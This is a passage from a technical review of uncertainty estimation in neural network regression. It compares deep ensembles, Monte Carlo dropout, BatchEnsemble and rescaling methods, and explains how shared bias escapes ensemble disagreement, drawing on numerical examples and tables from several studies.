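The total variance is correct, since the expected squared difference between a new observation and 0.6 is 0.17. A 95% interval from −0.21 to 1.41 contains almost every observation, though nearly all of them fall between 0.8 and 1.2. This may be acceptable to someone who needs only a safe interval, but someone deciding whether to collect more data would wrongly conclude that it could not help.

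If the members disagree, the usual formula also counts their disagreement twice. Suppose the true mean is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and two members predict 0.5 and 0.7. Their variance heads learn 0.26 and 0.10, which average 0.18. This average already includes the noise (0.01), the squared error of the ensemble's mean (0.16), and the disagreement (0.01). The formula adds the disagreement again and gives a predictive variance of 0.19, but the ensemble's expected squared error is 0.17. The shared error is still classified as noise.

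This derivation assumes that the network sees many observations near $x$ and does not fit each one individually. If a flexible network fits a lone observation exactly, the residual is zero and the loss falls without limit as $s$ shrinks, so the network underestimates the noise. In a gap with no observations, the loss does not constrain $s$, so an error that all the networks share there may appear in neither term.

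### Bias in a simulation

Jiménez and colleagues measured the shared error in a simulation. The true function oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data have little noise, and is smooth on the right, where the data are noisy. They resampled the data, trained networks on each new dataset, and averaged the deviations of the predictions from the true function. They also measured how far the estimated noise was from the true noise. The table gives averages over the test inputs.

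| Method | Bias, 100 points | Bias, 500 points | Noise error, 100 points | Noise error, 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training (reference) | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.248 | 0.076 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.147 | 0.100 | 0.235 | 0.122 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.190 | 0.119 | 0.334 | 0.163 |

They write that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate, but they compare a bias in the units of $y$ with a variance in squared units. If we take the square root of the variance so that the units match, the bias is still larger for both methods, at 1.3 to 2.0 times the standard deviation of the ensemble's or the dropout network's predictions. These bias figures may include some data variance, because they come from five runs, while the reference averages many more networks and datasets.

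Five times as much data reduced the bias by only about a third. On the left, the ensemble's mean missed the oscillations, its noise estimate was far above the true noise, and its members disagreed little. With more data, the noise estimates improved on the right but stayed too high on the left. A network that fits a flat line through the middle of the oscillations has a mean squared error of about 0.5, so its variance head learns a variance of about 0.5 there, roughly 300 times the true noise variance of 0.0016 at $x=0.2$.

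The effect was much smaller on the taxi records. An ensemble trained on 1% of the data estimated an average noise variance of 0.1222, almost exactly the benchmark of 0.1218 for the true noise, and dropout estimated 0.1284. The ensemble's gap was larger where the model's bias was high. However, Jiménez and colleagues obtained the benchmark from the variance heads of five networks trained on all 1.2 million records. The comparison therefore cannot detect any shared error that remains with the full data, because the benchmark contains it too.

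### How likelihood training can leave the mean underfitted

The variance head records the error of the mean, and it can also stop training from correcting that error, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*.

The gradient of the Gaussian loss with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/s$, where $s$ is the predicted variance, so a large predicted variance weakens the correction. Suppose a network has an error of 0.5 at one input and 0.01 at another, and its predicted variances already equal the squared errors, 0.25 and 0.0001. Squared-error training would give gradients of 0.5 and 0.01, so the badly fitted input would have 50 times the influence. The Gaussian loss gives gradients of 2 and 100, which reverses the ratio. Training then improves the regions that already fit well and does little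 for the others, which keeps the predicted variance high in the poorly fitted regions.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this on $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates, while one trained with the likelihood loss still fit poorly after ten million. The second network first learned roughly the best straight line and a variance that matched the residuals, then began to fit the curve from one side. Training tends to stay at the straight line because observations lie about equally above and below it, so their gradients cancel. A network stuck on a flat line would learn a noise variance of about 0.08, some 800 times the true value. The failure persisted across optimisers, network designs and training settings, so there is little reason to expect ensemble members to expose it by disagreeing.

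Likelihood training can neglect important inputs. In a task of predicting how an object moves after an agent acts, Seitzer and colleagues found that likelihood training assigned high uncertainty to a fraction of the examples and in effect ignored them. These examples captured the non-trivial physical interactions.

Their fix, called β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by $s^\beta$ and treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes $(\mu-y)/s^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary likelihood, and $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend starting with 0.5. The table gives the root mean squared test error for some of their tasks.

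| Task | Likelihood | β-NLL, β = 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 4.96 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |
| Sliding object | 0.0192 | 0.0064 | 0.0068 |

The fix usually helped, but not on the yacht data. Squared error gave the most accurate mean on all three small benchmark datasets.

β-NLL makes the error of the mean smaller without changing where the remaining error goes. The gradient for the variance is now proportional to $s-(y-\mu)^2$ divided by $s^{2-\beta}$. The divisor changes how fast $s$ moves, but the average gradient is still zero exactly when $s=\sigma^2+(f-\mu)^2$. Jiménez and colleagues make the same point about β-NLL, and about the older practice of training the mean alone for a while before training the variance. If the true value is 1 and the network ends up predicting 0.6 anyway, the variance head still learns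 0.17.

### Ensembles of ensembles

Networks can also come to agree because each one already averages over many possibilities. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) starts with a case where the arithmetic is exact, in which each model is itself a sub-ensemble and predicts the average of its members' predictions. Averaging $M$ networks divides their variance by $M$, so if individual networks have a variance of 0.04, the variance between sub-ensembles of eight is 0.005. The other 0.035 is variance within the sub-ensembles, which is lost when only their averages are compared.

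Kirsch tested this on a sine curve with four training points, using ten sub-ensembles of 1 to 64 small networks each. As the sub-ensembles grew, the spread between them shrank, even in the gaps between training points. Kirsch also grouped 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. Larger groups disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, and disagreement became slightly worse at separating these unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

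The value 0.005 is valid as an estimate of how far another average of eight networks would land from this one, and misleading only as an estimate of uncertainty about the true function. If all the networks share an error of 0.4, its square is 0.16 whether the sub-ensembles have one member or a thousand.

Kirsch further hypothesizes that a single large network internally averages over many units that act like smaller networks, so an ensemble of large networks would resemble an ensemble of ensembles. In a supporting experiment, ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also trained ten masks to select parts of one wide network that differed as much as possible while still fitting the training data. The disagreement among these parts came close to that of a full ensemble of equally wide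 networks.

This result is suggestive, but the search for masks rewarded diversity, so it shows only that diverse parts can be found in a wide network. It doesn't show that the network's output is an average of them. Kirsch says the results do not establish the mechanism, and calls a proposed link to the theory of infinitely wide networks speculative. The link is weaker than Kirsch suggests. Kirsch writes that all infinitely wide networks converge to the same function whatever their initialisation, but in the formula that He and colleagues analysed, the function a network starts with still contributes to its output away from the data.

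### Larger networks, less disagreement

Kirsch was trying to explain a result from Fellaji and Pennerath's *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024). They varied the number of training images and the width of networks with two hidden layers, and measured mutual information, the entropy-based form of disagreement, for ensembles of ten networks and for Monte Carlo dropout at a rate of 0.5. They expected mutual information to fall with more data and rise with more parameters, since a larger model can fit the same data in more ways.

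On handwritten digits, disagreement among the sampled networks fell with more data and with larger networks, for both Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. On CIFAR-10 photographs, some of the lowest values occurred with large networks and few images, where the highest had been expected. The larger networks were at least as accurate as the smaller ones, so poor training does not explain their lower disagreement. In a separate test with ensembles of ten ResNet18 networks, disagreement rose with the number of training images up to about a thousand, then began to fall.

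More parameters need not produce more disagreement, because extra weights can leave the function unchanged, as the split ReLU units did, and a wider network may be a better model. The low disagreement with few images is harder to defend, because a network trained on a few hundred photographs has a great deal left to learn. Fellaji and Pennerath also found that, with this little data, the CIFAR-10 networks disagreed less about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, so using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images was worse than guessing. On handwritten digits, however, Kirsch found that detection improved slightly with width even as disagreement shrank, so a large drop in disagreement need not make the ranking of inputs worse.

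### Graph networks

Both 2024 studies of large networks measured disagreement mainly in classification. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) include four regression tasks in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* They trained ensembles of five graph neural networks, each with a variance head. These networks make predictions about connected items, such as the junctions of a road network, and compute each item's representation partly from those of its neighbours. Lower values in the table are better.

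| Dataset | Negative log-likelihood, one network | Negative log-likelihood, ensemble | Prediction error, one network | Prediction error, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 1.113 | 1.086 |
| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 1.215 | 1.132 |
| QM9 molecules (5% sample) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.384 | 0.362 |
| PEMS traffic speeds | 2.51 | 2.39 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

Outside PEMS, the ensemble typically assigned the test answers about 5% more likelihood than a single network did, and 14% more on Chameleon. Vieira and colleagues put the usual gain in computer vision at about 20%. On PEMS, the ensemble did worse than a trivial baseline (score 1.37) that predicts the same normal distribution everywhere. The ensemble's predictions had a lower error than the baseline's, 13.6 against 16.4, but its uncertainty was far too low.

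One study tested what the members' disagreement contributed by removing it from the ensemble's variance while keeping the average prediction. On Artnetviews and QM9, the log-likelihood barely changed, so nearly all of the ensemble's gain came from a more accurate average. The study also averaged the members' weights into a single network, which generally did worse than one member. The members had therefore reached different weights that computed nearly the same function.

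They also report a ratio of epistemic to aleatoric variance well below 1, compared with about 5 in the vision regression of Kendall and Gal. This is weaker evidence of a collapse, because a noisy dataset should have a low ratio anyway, and a variance head that absorbs the shared error lowers it further.

Their explanation is that message passing, the exchange of information between neighbours, makes neighbouring predictions similar. All members fit the labelled items, so their deviations from the ensemble's mean are close to zero there. If the deviations also change little from neighbour to neighbour, they cannot become large anywhere that is well connected to labelled items. Vieira and colleagues turn this into a bound. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of squared differences across the graph's edges. If the members fit the labels exactly and their average energy is at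 most $\rho$, the disagreement summed over all items is at most

$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the least energy that fits the labels and $\lambda$ measures how well the labelled items connect to the others.

Suppose three junctions lie in a row on a road, and the outer two have known values 0 and 2. If the middle prediction is $1+e$, the energy is $(1+e)^2+(1-e)^2 = 2+2e^2$. The least energy is 2, at a prediction of 1, and $\lambda$ is 2. If the members' average energy is 2.5, their variance at the middle junction is at most $(2.5-2)/2=0.25$. This bound is the same whether the true value there is 1 or 5, because it does not depend on the true values at unlabelled items. It therefore explains why the members agree but gives no reason to trust their agreement.

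The bound allows disagreement but does not guarantee it. On PEMS, a graph network with a fitted distribution over its weights scored 1.32, slightly better than the trivial baseline, although it belonged to the same family as the ensemble's members. The training method therefore matters as well as the architecture. Young argues similarly that, in the example where all networks predict 50% for a hidden bit, an ensemble that sampled the posterior would have half its members predict nearly 0 and half nearly 1, and would show the correct epistemic uncertainty.

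Members can also share a component. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tests ensembles of three networks that predict how a scene will change. The paper's explanation of its results depends on the members sharing one frozen encoder, the part that turns images into numbers. If an encoder gives two different scenes the same numbers, each network that relies on it must make the same prediction for both scenes.

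### When agreement is justified

In defence of ensembles, their members are sometimes right to agree. An architecture is a form of prior knowledge, and if it suits the task, a modest amount of data may be enough to determine the function. For example, neighbouring junctions often have similar traffic speeds, and a network built on that assumption should make more confident predictions than one that is not. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that moderate smoothing is known to help, and they found the largest gain from ensembling on Chameleon, where neighbours tend to differ. Rügamer expects ordinary ensembles of correctly specified models to give much the same predictive uncertainty as ensembles that also sample the posterior around each member, except when data are scarce.

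In the three-junction example, the reply holds if the middle value is near 1 and fails if it is 5. The networks disagree by the same amount in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires observations that the networks did not train on. Jiménez and colleagues therefore recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge of the domain.

The obvious version of this check does not work, as we can see by comparing the earlier ensemble, which predicts 0.6 when the truth is 1, with one that predicts exactly 1.

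| Quantity | Correct ensemble | Ensemble with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated noise variance | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Mean squared error on held-out data | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Average held-out residual, $y-\mu$ | 0 | 0.4 |

In both columns the held-out squared error equals the predicted variance, so both ensembles look perfectly calibrated, but the average residual differs between them. With 25 held-out observations near this input, its standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{25}=0.02$, so an average of 0.4 could not plausibly be chance. The residuals must come from a region small enough for the error to keep its sign, because across a full oscillation of the curve in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, positive and negative errors would cancel and the average would be close to zero.

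An independent estimate of the noise avoids that problem. Given two observations at the same input, half their squared difference equals the noise variance on average, regardless of what the networks predict. A known instrument precision serves the same purpose. Without either, a better model can still show that some of the estimated noise is reducible error. If another model has a held-out squared error of 0.05 at these inputs, then at least 0.12 of the estimated noise variance of 0.17 was reducible. Jiménez and colleagues also mention methods that train a second model to predict the first one's held-out errors. These methods are robust to bias, but they too need an estimate of the noise to isolate the epistemic part.

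Held-out data must also come from the conditions in which people will use the network. Vieira and colleagues split Artnetviews so that the test items had more closely connected neighbourhoods than the training items. The ensemble explained 0.360 of the variance on this split, down from 0.599 on an ordinary split, and its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%. A check on ordinary held-out items would have missed this increase in error.

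## Dropout and ensembles compared on the same tasks

With either method, the spread of predictions doesn't reflect an error that all the networks share. To find out which spread better measures epistemic uncertainty, researchers have to compare both with the truth, or with a reference posterior, on the same task.

The design of such a comparison can decide its result. Both methods should use the same base network, since a better network makes smaller errors regardless of its uncertainty estimate. The dropout rate needs tuning, because the disagreement in the one-weight model changed fiftyfold with the rate. Each method also needs several training runs, since the random seed can change the fit considerably. If researchers rescale one method's spread to match errors on held-out data, they should rescale the other's too.

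The number of predictions also affects how well spread tracks error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) estimated the spread of one dropout network's predictions of the airflow around a wing section. In one test case, the rank correlation between spread and error was 0.570 with 5 passes, 0.645 with 20 and 0.658 with 40. Comparing 20 dropout passes with five ensemble members therefore slightly favours dropout.

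### Two targets at the same input

Most regression benchmarks score a forecast on one target at a time, and no such score can separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. Suppose two forecasts both give the target at some input a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In forecast A all of the variance is noise, while in forecast B 0.1 is noise and 0.9 is epistemic. The two forecasts get the same score whatever the target turns out to be.

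Now suppose we observe the target twice at that input, as $y_1 = f(x)+\varepsilon_1$ and $y_2 = f(x)+\varepsilon_2$. To forecast the pair, we pick a network at random and draw both targets from its distribution. For a given network the two draws are independent, so they vary together only because the network's mean varies:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y_1,y_2) = \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mu(x,\theta)).$$

The covariance equals the disagreement, which is 0 in forecast A and 0.9 in forecast B. If we treat both forecasts as jointly normal, two possible pairs have the following log densities.

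| Observed pair | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | −2.94 | −1.61 |
| 1.0 and −0.9 | −2.74 | −10.03 |

Two similar values favour forecast B, in which the function was uncertain and the noise small. Two very different values strongly favour forecast A.

Repeated observations also give a direct estimate of the error that the disagreement ought to match. If $\mu_*$ is the average prediction, the two noise terms are independent and average to zero, so

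$$\mathbb{E}[(y_1-\mu_*)(y_2-\mu_*)] = (f-\mu_*)^2.$$

For the ensemble whose members all predict 0.6 when the true value is 1, this product averages 0.16, while the disagreement is 0.

Few regression datasets contain two targets at the same input, which makes it hard to separate noise from model error. Deterministic simulations avoid this problem because they always give the same output for the same input. The target is the true value of the function, so the whole error is epistemic in the broad sense that includes bias. We can therefore fairly test whether a band built only from disagreement between predictions contains the target. That test was unfair on the song release years that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used, because those targets were noisy.

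### Closeness to a reference posterior

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran several chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on neural networks, using the whole dataset at every step, and compared methods that need less computation with this reference. The predictions of deep ensembles were about as close to the reference as those of a standard sampler that adds noise to the training steps, and closer than those of standard variational inference. The ensembles' predictive distributions still differed from the reference.

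Gal and Ghahramani also derive dropout as a form of variational inference, but with an unusual distribution over weights, so the result for the standard form does not automatically apply to it. For regression, the gap experiment by Djupskås and colleagues is more direct evidence, because only networks from different seeds reproduced the higher variance that the references showed in the gap.

Izmailov and colleagues also found that Bayesian networks were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs but generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data came from a shifted source. A method can therefore approximate the reference posterior closely and still predict badly on shifted data.

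In the particle-energy experiment by Thaler and colleagues, the ensemble's uncertainty had a similar shape to that of the reference posterior. Both peaked at moderate distances beyond the training range, partly because the network's design forces the energy smoothly to zero at a fixed distance. The ensemble matched the size of the reference uncertainty less well, because it was overconfident at short distances.

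Later work has mostly compared ensembles with other approximations. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* reports that sufficiently large plain ensembles generally match or beat ensembles of Bayesian networks on familiar data. The Bayesian versions did better on unfamiliar data but lost some performance on familiar data.

Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared ensembles with variational Bayesian networks on regression, but did not test dropout. They trained small networks to predict the energies of titanium dioxide structures and organic molecules. Ensembles did better on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty, whether trained on all the titanium dioxide data or a fifth of it. The main exceptions were calibration error and accuracy in predicting the molecular energies.

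### A crash test that favours dropout

Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained surrogates, networks that replace a slow simulation, to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a frontal impact. The simulations differed only in the thicknesses of two steel parts. The dropout network learned its dropout rates through concrete dropout and made 50 passes per prediction. The ensemble had ten members of the same design. Chavare trained both on 85 simulations and tested them on five others, checking at 101 moments whether the true displacement of one point lay within two standard deviations of the prediction.

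| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 4.50% | 2.89% |
| Moments with the truth inside the band | 100% | 42.2% |
| Average width of the band | 13.8 mm | 7.7 mm |

The 2.89% is the average of the ten members' errors, so the error of their combined prediction can be no higher.

The ensemble's low coverage is an example of shared error. Nine of the ten members had errors between 2.45% and 2.50%, while the tenth trained badly and had an error of 6.69%. In two test runs the members agreed to within a few millimetres and were wrong in the same direction, so the band contained the truth only 5% or 6% of the time. In the other three runs the badly trained member widened the band to 10 or 11 mm, and coverage rose to about 66%. Without that member, the ensemble's coverage would probably have been far lower.

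Dropout clearly had the safer band here, but the experiment does not show that its spread tracked epistemic uncertainty. The band's average width was between 12.6 and 15.3 mm in every run, and the run with the narrowest band had above-average error. A constant band of about 14 mm might have done as well. The test is also small, because consecutive moments of one crash at one point are not independent observations. A two-standard-deviation band should have about 95% coverage, so 100% may mean that the band is too wide.

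Chavare argues that learning the dropout rates removes the arbitrary choice of rate, because the spread then reflects how much redundancy the network can maintain. But part of that choice remains, since the entropy term that pushes the rates toward one half had a fixed weight of 0.001. In Gal and colleagues' derivation, this weight falls as the dataset grows. With a fixed weight, duplicating the data leaves the spread unchanged, as it does with a fixed rate. Tangsali and colleagues' dropout networks have the same limitation, with a weight of 0.0001.

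### Cars of a familiar and an unfamiliar shape

Tangsali and colleagues ran a larger test on car aerodynamics. They trained surrogate models on 3,252 fastbacks to predict the pressure and friction at each point on the surface, then tested them on 100 other fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estate cars, whose rear ends differ most from the fastbacks'. They used the same base network for concrete dropout with 20 passes and for an ensemble of five. They computed uncertainty bands for all the predicted quantities, with a target coverage of 95%.

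| Measure | Fastback, dropout | Fastback, ensemble | Estate, dropout | Estate, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure error | 20.5% | 20.8% | 24.4% | 28.0% |
| Coverage, original spread | 51.1% | 68.1% | 48.2% | 66.6% |
| Coverage, rescaled spread | 94.8% | 95.4% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| Rank correlation of spread and error | 0.561 | 0.549 | 0.565 | 0.564 |

Dropout matched the ensemble at identifying the parts of a car where the error was large, and it predicted pressure more accurately for estate cars. Both original spreads were far too small, and dropout's was the smaller relative to its error. Since the simulations contain no noise, both methods underestimated the error in the function itself. A third method, which put a Gaussian process on top of the network, had a rank correlation of about 0.61 from its posterior variance alone, higher than dropout or the ensemble.

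The ensemble was better at detecting unfamiliar cars. A randomly chosen estate car had a larger average spread than a randomly chosen fastback 88% of the time with the ensemble and 65% with dropout. Neither method reliably separated notchbacks from fastbacks. The ensemble's pressure error was 35% higher on estate cars than on fastbacks, but its spread was only 11% higher. With dropout, the error was 18% higher and the spread 3% higher. Both methods were therefore more overconfident on the unfamiliar shape, even when their spread was large enough to flag it.

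They trained the dropout network three times and found little variation between runs, but they did not repeat the ensemble.

Drag, the total force on the car, is a weighted sum of pressure and friction over the surface, so its uncertainty depends on how the predictions at different points vary together. If 10,000 points each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 when they vary independently and 10,000 when they are perfectly correlated. Tangsali and colleagues calculated the drag uncertainty first by treating the points as independent, and then from each network's complete prediction. The second calculation gave a standard deviation 15 to 22 times as large for the ensemble, but only about 1.1 times as large for dropout.

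Ensemble members differ over whole regions of the car, whereas most of the differences between dropout passes cancel when summed to compute drag. Comparing variances at single points would not show this. However, the ensemble's larger drag uncertainty is not necessarily more accurate, because neither method's drag uncertainty consistently matched the drag errors.

### Turbulence, carbon and house prices

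Grogan and colleagues compared an ensemble of 40 networks with 150 dropout passes on noise-free data from a two-input formula for turbulent flow. The test inputs came from the same range as the training data. The ensemble's root mean squared error was 0.00043. Dropout's was 0.00124, which was worse than the 0.00068 of a single network without dropout.

They conclude that the ensemble was overconfident and dropout underconfident. For the ensemble, they point to a region where its error of 0.018 was three times its standard deviation. But the ensemble's spread was probably about the right size overall and too small in particular places. An ensemble's squared error is lower than the average squared error of its members by the variance of their predictions. If the single network was typical of the members, the ensemble's improvement over it implies a standard deviation of about 0.00053, slightly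 more than the ensemble's error of 0.00043.

The dropout result is harder to interpret because Grogan and colleagues give the dropout rate as 0.1%. At that rate, all 40 hidden units would stay on in about 96% of passes, so the spread would come from about six of the 150 passes.

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, used 100 models for each method, which removes the imbalance in sample size. Their networks predict the energies and forces of carbon atoms. They compared dropout at a rate of 0.1, independent random starts, resampled datasets, and snapshots of one network during training. They then calculated properties that depend on arrangements of atoms unlike the training data, such as the energy of a crystal as it is compressed or stretched. As the errors grew, the uncertainty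 estimates often levelled off or fell.

Noisy data complicate the comparison, as *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) illustrates. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues trained small networks with variance heads on Californian house prices, scaled between 0 and 1. They used either ten ensemble members or a fixed dropout rate of 0.1, and averaged the results over five seeds. In a second version, they kept all examples with extreme values of two important features out of the training set, and these examples made up about half of the test set.

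| Quantity | Familiar, dropout | Familiar, ensemble | Shifted, dropout | Shifted, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, approximate | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Disagreement | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.176 | 0.386 |
| Total predicted variance | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.226 | 0.417 |

On familiar data, the disagreement among dropout's predictions was too large on average, because it exceeded their squared error, which includes the noise. On shifted data, the ensemble was far more accurate than dropout. However, the ensemble's predicted variance was about 13 times its squared error, while dropout's predicted variance was about three quarters of its squared error. A few extreme inputs may dominate these averages. When Blørstad and colleagues ranked the houses by predicted uncertainty, the ensemble was better than dropout at identifying the difficult ones in both versions.

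These comparisons differ on most of the points that affect fairness.

| Study | Dropout rate | Ensemble members | Both spreads rescaled | Shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavare | Learned | 10 | No | No |
| Tangsali and colleagues | Learned | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Grogan and colleagues | 0.1% | 40 | No | No |
| Kurniawan and colleagues | 0.1 | 100 | No | Yes |
| Blørstad and colleagues | 0.1 | 10 | No | Yes |

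The car experiment is the most informative of the five about disagreement, because its targets are noise-free, its test sets are large and it includes unfamiliar shapes. It favours ensembles for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but gives little reason to prefer either method for locating errors within a prediction.

### Cost and cheaper ensembles

Dropout needs less training compute and storage than an ensemble, but it can need more compute at prediction time. In the car experiment, the ensemble needed four more training runs than dropout but 15 fewer evaluations per car. If a training run takes as much compute as a million evaluations, the ensemble uses less compute overall after about 270,000 cars. However, the ensemble's estimate is noisier because it uses five predictions per car instead of 20.

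*BatchEnsemble*, which Wen, Tran and Ba proposed in 2020, reduces the cost by letting the members share most of their weights. Every member uses the same weight matrix $W$ in a layer, but has its own vectors $r_k$, $s_k$ and $b_k$. Member $k$ turns the layer's input $z$ into

$$\phi\big((W^\top (z\odot r_k))\odot s_k + b_k\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and $\phi$ is the activation function. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten members share a million weights and add 30,000 of their own. Ten separate networks would need ten million. Like a dropout mask, the vectors rescale the units of a shared network, but each member's vectors are trained and then stay fixed.

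Blørstad and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble was about as good as a deep ensemble on tabular data and time series, and generally better than dropout. On the house prices it had 3,704 parameters, compared with 14,100 for the ensemble and 1,410 for dropout. On the shifted prices it was as accurate as the ensemble, and its disagreement was 0.073, compared with the ensemble's 0.386. Its total predicted variance, 0.111, was more than three times its squared error, but the ensemble's was much further off. BatchEnsemble also made the most accurate forecasts of US electricity production and of daily temperatures in Melbourne.

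On images, by contrast, Blørstad and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues in which BatchEnsemble was clearly worse than deep ensembles in both accuracy and uncertainty. They suggest that the members cannot differ enough in convolutional networks, which already reuse each weight across an image. They acknowledge that this does not explain why an ordinary feedforward network also did worse on handwritten digits. In their own tests on a ten-layer network, performance was significantly worse when fewer than eight layers had separate vectors, which suggests that the members need to differ in almost all layers.

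### Rescaling the spread

The cheapest correction for a spread of the wrong size is to multiply it by a constant. Tangsali and colleagues calculated the constant for each predicted quantity from 100 fastbacks that they had kept out of training:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{e_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

where $e_i$ is the error and $\sigma_i$ the predicted standard deviation at point $i$. The constants were between 3.6 and 5.0 for dropout and between 2.6 and 3.4 for the ensemble, and they brought the coverage on new fastbacks close to 95%.

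Multiplying every standard deviation by a constant preserves their ratios, so it changes neither the ranking of inputs nor the relative growth of the spread on unfamiliar data. If a network's error is 0.5 near the training data and 5 in a gap, a constant can correct an ensemble's spread that is too small but proportional to the error, but it can't correct dropout's spread when that is the same in both places, as in the gap experiment.

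| Quantity | Near the data | In the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.5 | 5 |
| Dropout spread | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.1 | 1 |
| Dropout spread × 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ensemble spread × 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

With constants calculated near the data, the ensemble is correct everywhere and dropout is ten times too confident in the gap. Including the gap would raise dropout's constant to about 3.6, which is seven times too large near the data and still too small in the gap. Correcting the shape of dropout's uncertainty would require observations in the gap, which would also let the network learn the function there.

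Tangsali and colleagues found this problem in two other tests of dropout. In the wing-section test, errors at unfamiliar wind angles were about twice as large as predicted after the spread was rescaled on familiar angles. In a car-crash test, two of the seven held-out runs had errors 1.77 times those of the others, but their average spread was smaller both before and after rescaling.

On noisy data, a single constant also stretches the disagreement until it covers the noise. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, avoid this by using two constants. Their interval at input $x$ has the simplified form

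$$\hat f(x) \pm \big(\gamma_1\,a(x) + \gamma_2\,e(x)\big),$$

where $a(x)$ is an estimate of the noise and $e(x)$ is the spread of an ensemble. The method works as follows:

1. Train the ensemble and estimate the noise from its errors on the training data.
2. For each candidate ratio $\gamma_2/\gamma_1$, find the smallest $\gamma_1$ at which the intervals contain the required share of held-out targets.
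3. Keep the ratio with the lowest quantile loss, which penalises both wide intervals and missed targets.

In simulations, intervals based on noise alone missed too many targets where data were sparse. Intervals based on the epistemic part alone were slightly too narrow where data were plentiful and much too wide outside those regions. Intervals that combined the two stayed near the intended coverage in both places. Azizi and colleagues also applied the method to deep ensembles on 17 real datasets. Its intervals were on average 28.6% narrower than those from the ensemble's spread alone and 13.4% narrower than those from a noise estimate alone. They did not test dropout, although the method can use any estimate of the epistemic part.

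The two constants can correct the balance between noise and disagreement, but they cannot widen the interval in a gap in the training data if neither estimate rises there.

The ratio is also an unreliable measure of how much uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose the noise estimate is 2 and the ensemble's spread is 1 at every input, and the intervals need a half-width of 10. Then $\gamma_1=5$ with $\gamma_2=0$ works, and so does $\gamma_1=0$ with $\gamma_2=10$. Held-out targets can distinguish between these choices only if the two estimates vary differently across inputs. On house prices in Ames, Iowa, the chosen ratio was 14 with all the training data and 100 with a fifth of it. We would expect the ratio to rise with less data, but 100 was also the largest value that Azizi and colleagues allowed. Two targets at the same input would give more direct evidence, because their covariance depends only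 on the epistemic part.
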